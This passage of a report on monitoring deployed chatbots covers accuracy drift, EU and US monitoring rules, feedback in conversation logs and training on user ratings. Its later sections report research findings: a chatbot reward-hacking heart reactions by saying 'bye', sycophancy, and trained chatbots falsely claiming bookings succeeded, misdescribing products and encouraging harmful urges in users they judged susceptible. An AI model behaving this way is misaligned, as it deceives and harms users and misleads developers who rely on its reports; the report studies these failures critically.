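If each level of confidence is still as reliable as before, 59% is the best estimate and ATC's is nine points too low. In practice, models often become more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, which would bring the true figure closer to ATC's estimate. This may help explain why Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They tested it on classifiers, mainly image classifiers, not on chatbots.

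All three estimates fail when drift changes how often confident answers are right. Suppose a health authority halves the recommended dose of a common drug, but the chatbot keeps recommending the old dose with 95% confidence. Users ask the same questions, so the new answers have the same spread of confidence as the checked ones. ATC and the level-by-level method both put accuracy at 70%, and average confidence puts it at 81%. If 20 of the 36 correct answers at the top confidence level have become wrong, true accuracy is 50%.

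A better formula cannot remove this weakness. Garg and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so every method relies on assumptions about the kind of drift. The estimates are most useful for deciding when to pay experts to check more answers.

Chatbots that express nearly the same confidence every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when the evidence was buried, are also a problem for ATC. The threshold would have to fall within that narrow range, so a slight change in the percentages the model tends to state could change the accuracy estimate a lot.

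### The European Union's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and many medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because people ask it about their health. The provider must have a written monitoring plan, and its monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. The article does not set a sample size or a limit on how far accuracy may fall.

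User reports can enter through data from deployers (the organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or an employer) or from "other sources", which could include complaints from patients or job applicants. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to provide a feedback form.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan, but must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The amendments also postpone the rules on which systems are high-risk and what requirements they must meet. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

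The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. Article 72 is in a chapter that the postponement does not mention, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists monitoring as applying from that date to AI in certain regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed.

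The later dates seem more realistic, because the monitoring is meant to show that a system still meets certain requirements, and those requirements do not apply yet. The amended Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before the later dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that sells a recruitment tool to private employers in 2026 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to monitor it under Article 72.

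Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission consulted on draft guidance for these reports in September 2025 but had not published the final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA reviews many AI devices before they go on sale. A manufacturer that wants to change an approved device generally has to apply again, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The manufacturer can avoid reapplying by getting a plan for future changes approved in advance, provided that the changes follow the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, but drift can lower accuracy even when no one changes the device.

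The FDA has so far issued proposals and questions about drift. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains nonbinding recommendations for managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the coming year. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) describes the FDA's September 2025 request for public input on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs.

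In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices built on language models. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the law firm Katten, it suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own. Another company often supplies that model, and an update to it could change how the device behaves. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

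Manufacturers of medical devices must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report problems voluntarily. This system suits devices that break, but a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87% may go unreported because each extra error looks like the kind of mistake the device has always made.

ECRI is trying to fill part of this gap. In August 2026 it extended its problem reporting network to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care (ECRI, 2026). In December it announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, and it has been looking for hospitals to help develop the method. Such monitoring would be new for much of the industry. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

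### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST publishes standards and advice but does not regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary for companies, recommends that organisations monitor systems after release, gather input from users, and give people a way to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions. Federal agencies have their own monitoring requirements.

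Rao and colleagues (2026) list the difficulties of monitoring but don't give instructions for doing it. They divide monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works as intended, infrastructure, human factors, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Under human factors, workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, and that those who do respond are mostly unhappy. Others may not report a problem because reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

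Participants also wanted to know more about who was using a system, such as whether the users were children or doctors, because this affects how much harm an error can do. Finding out may require developers to read or analyse private conversations, and several participants were unsure how to do that while protecting privacy.

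## Conversation logs: what user feedback records and what it leaves out

Experts can grade only a small sample of a chatbot's answers, but conversation logs contain all of them, often followed by the user's reaction. To monitor a chatbot with these reactions, developers must find them among ordinary messages and work out how they relate to answer quality.

### Finding feedback in ordinary messages

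Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took their five categories of implicit feedback from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. Suppose a chatbot has just recommended a train:

| Category | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "What I need is a list of evening trains" |
| Correction | "No, the 8:15 only runs on weekdays" |
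| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure it stops there?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |

Researchers first label some conversations by hand and check that two people give the same labels. They then write instructions for a language model, have it label the same conversations, and compare its labels with the human ones. If they match closely enough, the model can label the rest.

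Liu, Zhang and Choi did this with 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, with a kappa of 0.74, and less well on the detailed categories, with a kappa of 0.60. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

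The language model, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback, but more than 60% of all the labelled messages did too, so picking at random would have been about as precise.

The instructions from the 2024 paper found even less, 27%. That paper's own method detected feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations and in 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS. The true numbers are probably higher. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages.

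A simpler method is to look for emotion. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a model labelled about 7% of the messages to Google's coding assistant as negative and 1% as positive. Two researchers checked 150 messages and agreed with 75% of the model's labels, including 85% of the negative ones. They also had to correct for pasted error messages, which the model often misclassified as anger.

### When and why users react

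In the hand-labelled conversations, negative feedback was common in later messages and praise was rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports praise in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often leave without comment. Users who have given up also leave, so a conversation that ends without feedback is hard to interpret.

Most complaints in LMSYS and WildChat were about answers the model gave, rather than refusals to answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi compared 1,000 responses that came before negative feedback, 1,000 that came before praise and 1,000 chosen at random from each collection. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the groups.

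This is also the closest these log studies come to showing how users react when an assistant expresses doubt. The evidence is weak because each group contained at most a few dozen refusals, and models often refuse for reasons other than doubt. Comparing hedged answers with unhedged ones could also mislead if a model hedges more on hard questions. Users may then complain more after hedged answers because more of those answers are wrong, even if the hedging doesn't bother them.

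Praise can be misleading too. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request. Treating all praise as a sign of quality would count these responses as successes.

### How many users rate answers, and which ones

Google's programmers rarely give explicit ratings, and the general public may give them even less often. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions from users of a popular Chinese assistant who had agreed to share their data. It found 65 dislikes, or about one in every 615 sessions.

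The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, together more than 230 for every dislike. Hong and colleagues found these by looking for messages that closely resembled the previous one, then had a language model check them. They also counted 756 "skims", where the user replied too quickly to have read the whole answer. These signals are ambiguous. Someone may repeat a request for a poem because they liked the first one and want another, or skim an answer because the first line was all they needed.

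The users who object are also unrepresentative. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label about 27,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill with AI and for failures. They counted a failure as visible if the user gave an overt sign of it. Their main analysis left out two unusual groups of conversations. It found that 64% of the most skilled users' conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled users, the figures were 24% and 12%.

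That makes about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations among the most skilled users and three among the least skilled. A developer counting complaints would see 13 times as many from the most skilled users, although their overall failure rate was less than three times as high. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks, which may explain why they had more failures.

However, the difference in visibility is partly a result of the method. The model rated users' skill from the same conversations, and it counted questioning the AI's answers as a sign of skill. The study therefore can't show that teaching people to use AI would make them report more errors.

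### Why average ratings can mislead

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 9,000 of them please the user. Pleased users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and annoyed users press thumbs-down 5% of the time. The developer then makes the thumbs-up button easier to find, which doubles the rate among pleased users. Later, the answers get worse:

| | Answers that please | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive ratings |
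|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9,000 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| After the button changes | 9,000 | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| After quality falls | 8,500 | 170 | 75 | 69% |

The average rises by 14 points while quality stays the same. After quality falls, it is still higher than it was at the start. This is selection bias: the people who rate differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result. If $q$ is the share of answers that please, and pleased and annoyed users rate at the rates $r_+$ and $r_-$, the share of positive ratings is

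$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_++(1-q)\,r_-}.$$

This equals $q$ only if the two rates are the same, or if everyone is pleased or nobody is. The developer sees the counts but not the rates. The first row's 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down would also occur if only 64% of answers pleased users, and pleased and displeased users both rated 1.4% of the time.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) propose a correction that groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. They tested it on a public set of answers with simulated biased ratings, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, while the best version of the correction was off by 4 to 13.

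That version needed a rough assumption about how often people press thumbs-up and how much more readily they press thumbs-down. Versions without it were wrong by 22 to 33 points. The example shows that counts alone can't separate quality from willingness to rate, although Morandi and Viswanathan maintain that developers can get these rates from their feedback records. A developer could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, but even a perfect correction would measure satisfaction rather than accuracy.

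### Whether feedback contains information that models lack

Feedback may tell a developer what was wrong with an answer as well as that something was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether this content was useful for training. They took conversations in which a user had apparently complained and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, either from scratch or with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both tests:

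| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: from scratch | MT-Bench: using feedback | WildBench: from scratch | WildBench: using feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest one possible reason, which is that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe straight away learns to add requirements nobody stated, which does more harm when the request is already detailed. The study's unreliable detector may also have contributed, since some of the supposed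 complaints were probably ordinary messages.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than this suggests and that the usual evaluations hide its value. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or removing a crucial detail. A model then revised each of the 2,000 faulty answers twice, once with short simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. They repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after filtering out about half of the complaints because they reflected only one user's wishes.

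Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also compared the two revisions without being told about the feedback. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not:

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
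| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback clearly helped, but the title is too strong. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed most problems without any feedback. The simulated feedback also revealed the solution, so part of the gain shows only that models can follow a correction. When the feedback indicated only that the answer was wrong, it helped the larger model by about three points instead of nine.

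The results for real complaints are less certain. On a sample of these, the judge and a human agreed poorly on whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The judge also checked whether a revision did what the user had asked, which favours the model that was given the request, even if the user was mistaken.

The last column is the study's most useful result for developers, because a judge that often prefers the uncorrected answer could make helpful feedback look worthless. GPT-4 scored Liu, Zhang and Choi's models, so this may have affected their results, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not repeat the training experiment.

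Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether models can detect dissatisfaction. They gave 26 models 1,000 answers that users had reacted well to and 1,000 that users had reacted badly to. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate, identified 89% of the answers with good reactions and 62% of those with bad reactions. Every model was too positive, and DeepSeek V3 identified only 12% of the answers with bad reactions. A model that the researchers trained on user feedback identified 72% of them. Language models had helped select the test cases, so dissatisfaction may be harder to detect in ordinary conversations.

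### High ratings for potentially harmful conversations

Users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic staff, used software to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude had rated. It looked for three risks: that Claude would distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing complete messages for them to send to a partner. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

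When the conversation showed that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied by the type of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, or adopted judgements that weren't their own, gave much lower ratings. Sharma and colleagues point out that signs of the latter two harms often included regret, whereas someone with a false belief may not know it is false.

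These ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. Users didn't see a safer version of the same conversation, and those who were pleased may have been especially willing to rate it. High-risk cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

Risky conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but selection bias also complicates this trend. Sharma and colleagues note that the share could grow if better models gave users fewer simple errors to complain about. For example, if 30 of 1,000 ratings concern risky conversations and improvements remove 250 complaints about simple errors, the risky share rises from 3% to 4% with no increase in the number of risky conversations.

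### Errors that nobody mentions

The biggest gap in the logs is errors that users don't notice. In the controlled study *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), people often mentioned factual accuracy when explaining their ratings, but a response's actual correctness had no significant effect on how correct they thought it was.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often AI systems fail without users showing that anything went wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 100,000 older WildChat conversations and labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Of the rest, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

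The 79% includes users who noticed a bad answer and left without comment, so it doesn't measure how many errors fool people. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log could not contain an objection to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The failures included answers that missed the user's goal as well as false statements. A second model agreed with Claude on 94% of the conversations, but two models can make the same mistakes.

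To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The original users never saw the new answers and could not have objected to them, so only the fall in the failure rate is informative.

Visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where answers are easy to check. A low rate of complaints is much weaker evidence that answers are right in subjects where they are harder to check.

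## Live tests and training on user feedback

Developers also use feedback to change their systems. If the feedback mostly records whether users were pleased, training on it will teach a chatbot to please them, whether or not its answers are right.

### From a click to a changed model

The developer logs each response and any user reaction to it. Most responses get no reaction, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a response is to get a reaction such as a thumbs-up. The reward model can score responses that no user has seen.

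The developer can use these scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to the same message, and the developer trains it on the one with the best score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that the chatbot is trained to increase. Reinforcement learning usually pushes the chatbot further than rejection sampling does towards answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

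Finally, the developer runs an A/B test to see whether users respond better to the new version than to the old one.

### Training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. This link was slightly stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up.

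Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million responses, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples to learn from. Its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that it scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with how many hearts those versions had received in live tests. But it seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so they considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

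Next, they trained three versions of a chatbot with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages in the live test. The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
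| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, or 280 more per million messages. It also added about 21,000 responses containing "bye", roughly 74 for every extra heart. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to someone who had typed gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

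Both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many responses with a question. This could make a chatbot worse at handling uncertainty, since it may need to ask someone with a headache how suddenly the pain began. However, the count included routine offers such as "How can I help you further?", so it's unclear how many useful questions were lost.

The smaller gain in hearts, 9.7%, is less certain than the larger one. The published margin of error puts it between about 1% and 19%, but that calculation assumes every message is independent. Because the test assigned versions by user, and one user can give many hearts, the real margin is probably wider. Neither gain shows that answers became more accurate. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

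### CharacterFlywheel

A later Meta project relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each.

The tests measured the breadth of engagement, which is how regularly people used the characters during the week, and its depth, which is the average use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, and they came from different versions.

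Depth can be misleading on its own. Suppose 50 people chat for 20 minutes a week and another 50 chat for 4 minutes, so the average is 12 minutes. If half of the light users leave, the average rises by 22% even though nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures are more informative together.

The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before its release, its answers had beaten the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on users' conversations, an unusually high rate. They had won only 43.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on conversations from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted, meaning it had learned the quirks of the first reward model. They now try to keep the win rate on that model below 65%. Engagement rose again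 in the next three versions.

Engagement can rise while accuracy falls. Version 7, the last one before the launch, scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the standard Llama model of the same size. On difficult mathematics problems, it scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0%. Training for social chat may have caused these losses in several ways, so they can't be attributed to the pursuit of engagement alone. The losses may matter little in a product meant for entertainment, but they would matter in one that people consult about their health.

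### Why Meta stopped short of direct training on reactions

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

| Problem | What users do | What the reward model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore an early clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers are better than clarifying questions |
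| Polite endings | Press thumbs-up as the conversation closes | Flattery and farewells are good |
| Uneven ratios | Give a different mix of positive and negative ratings for romantic role-play than for image requests | Some tasks deserve higher scores, whatever the quality of the answer |
| Earlier mood | Show in earlier messages whether they are satisfied | A response to a happy user is a good response |

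The second problem can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Nie and colleagues compare it to the fault OpenAI found in ChatGPT after an update in April 2025.

Instead, they took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses. They also predicted whether a user would press thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only as extra scores in rejection sampling. This limits how much users' reactions can change the model. But the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, so their labels made the reward less noisy but did not make it a measure of accuracy.

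Rejection sampling isn't a complete safeguard either. Han and colleagues also used it, repeatedly picking the best of four answers over about 10,000 steps, and the chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

### How ratings can discourage honest doubt

When users can't check an answer, they may rate a confident error above a correct answer with a hedge. In this invented example, a chatbot can give an answer plainly or begin with "I'm not sure, but". The table shows the percentage of ratings that are positive:

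| Answer | Users who can't check | Users who learn the truth before rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 80% | 90% |
| Plain and wrong | 80% | 10% |
| Hedged and correct | 60% | 80% |
| Hedged and wrong | 60% | 40% |

Suppose the chatbot's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If every user learns the truth, a hedged answer gets $0.6\times80+0.4\times40=64\%$ positive ratings on average and a plain one gets $0.6\times90+0.4\times10=58\%$, so training would favour the hedged answer. If nobody can check, the plain answer gets 80% and the hedged one 60%. A plain wrong answer gets more positive ratings than a hedged correct one unless more than about 22% of users learn the truth.

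The same figures show when hedging would pay off at other levels of confidence:

| Users who learn the truth | Hedging gets better ratings when confidence is |
|---|---|
| 100% | below 75% |
| 75% | below 58% |
| 50% | below 25% |
| 40% or fewer | never |

If all users could check the chatbot's answers, training on their ratings would make it hedge only when it is doubtful, but if few could, it would learn to speak plainly every time. The second result assumes that users who can't check dislike hedges. If they rated both styles equally, the cut-off for speaking plainly would stay at 75% as long as some users learned whether the answers were right.

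### Whether raters and reward models prefer confidence

Some evidence suggests that people penalise hedges. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI hedged when it estimated that its uncertainty was high. People accepted only 49% of the correct messages that it hedged, compared with 87% without the hedge. Across all correct messages, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment measured whether people accepted a message, but someone could reject a message and still rate it highly for honesty.

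*Relying on the Unreliable* examined raters' comparisons of texts in data used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the losing texts and 4.5% of the winning ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the losing texts. The raters therefore seem to have disliked hedges without favouring emphatic certainty. The difference in hedging was small, however, and some hedged texts may have lost because their content was worse.

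The reward model trained on this data had a much clearer preference, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A chatbot trained to increase that score would learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separated confidence from content by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently rated an answer higher with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than with a score of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also compared two chatbots before and after training on preferences, and found that their stated confidence went from varied to mostly high.

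The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last, which is close to the order in OpenAI's 2025 rules. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

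These reward models show that a reward based on preferences can penalize honest expressions of uncertainty. However, none of them were trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a live product, so they don't show how strongly ordinary users' ratings would have the same effect.

### Learning which users to mislead

A chatbot trained on feedback may also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model learned to produce more of what the simulated users had liked and less of what they had disliked.

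In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to respond badly if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded.

In another scenario, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who read 100 random conversations from such a system would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a user from that 2%.

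The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data had little effect. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about bookings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training.

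This is evidence that the training method can produce targeted harm, but not that any product has learned to cause it. The study had no real users, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful behaviour would earn better ratings. The descriptions made susceptible users fairly easy to recognise, though the effect remained when no user was described as gullible. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, but all the models tested were small by current standards.

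### Limiting or correcting the reward

The simplest remedy is to give users' reactions a low weight. In Han and colleagues' test, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight, compared with 16% with the higher one. The chatbot did not say goodbye repeatedly with the lower weight, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled. A low weight reduces the damage from a bad signal but doesn't make the signal a better measure of accuracy. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative of rewarding predicted hearts only when the response also gets a high helpfulness score.

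Another approach is to correct the reward model's bias toward confidence. Leng and colleagues further trained a reward model so that it gave higher scores to high stated confidence on good answers and to low stated confidence on bad ones. With this reward model, a Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

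Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If an answer scores $r$ without its confidence statement, the recent average score is $\bar r$ and the stated confidence is $s$, the adjusted reward is

$$r+2(r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 for one that scores a point below. This method also improved calibration in the experiments. In theory, however, a model that maximised this reward would state only 0% or 100%, because the reward changes linearly with $s$. Damani and colleagues' Brier penalty avoids this problem. Both of Leng and colleagues' methods also rely on preferences to decide which answers are good, so they can pass on any mistakes in those preferences.

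Fein and colleagues compared reward models' activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and removed the pattern that distinguished the two. This reduced the bias against hedges in all five models without lowering their average accuracy on a general test. A similar correction for stated confidence, applied at full strength, doubled the link between preferred confidence and correctness in one model but weakened it considerably in another. The researchers did not train chatbots with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether chatbots trained this way would hedge more appropriately.

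*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing one bias may strengthen another. For example, models tend to write longer answers when they are unsure, so a penalty for length could also discourage useful hedges.

### Rating answers after the outcome

Developers can instead ask for ratings once users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer asked about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot. The researchers scored the real result as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

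Training the chatbot on customers' immediate ratings raised their satisfaction but lowered the real result to below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and the real result both improved. The chatbot trained on delayed ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

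In the invented example about hedging, this would increase the share of users who learn the truth. It works well for purchases, because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution. For medical advice, developers would often have to simulate the outcome, and the simulation's accuracy would be limited by the simulator's medical knowledge.

A developer doesn't need ratings to judge accuracy when the correct answer is known. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training models with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which subtracts points for errors. The paper suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which means a model should answer only when it is more than about 99% confident. Experts would usually have to supply the correct answers to real users' questions.

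### Learning from users' corrections

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to train language models on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. For example, a user might ask for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", get the reply "YES, water is wet", and complain that they wanted only yes or no.

The method shows the model the original question again, this time with the complaint, and recalculates the probability of each token in its first answer. The learning signal for a token is

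$$A=\ln\frac{\text{probability with the complaint}}{\text{probability without it}}.$$

If the complaint lowers the probability of the unnecessary word "water" from 60% to 6%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. "YES" stays about as likely as before, so training hardly changes its probability. In the researchers' examples, unrelated follow-up messages produced signals close to zero.

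They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. The table shows the scores of two of them, where higher is better:

| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | Qwen3-8B: after | Qwen3-4B: before | Qwen3-4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Hard mathematics and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
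| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most scores improved, but the knowledge score changed by less than one point in all four models. The method therefore seems better at teaching models what users want than at making them more accurate. When the conversations were picked at random, the larger Qwen model improved less and its score for hard requests fell slightly.

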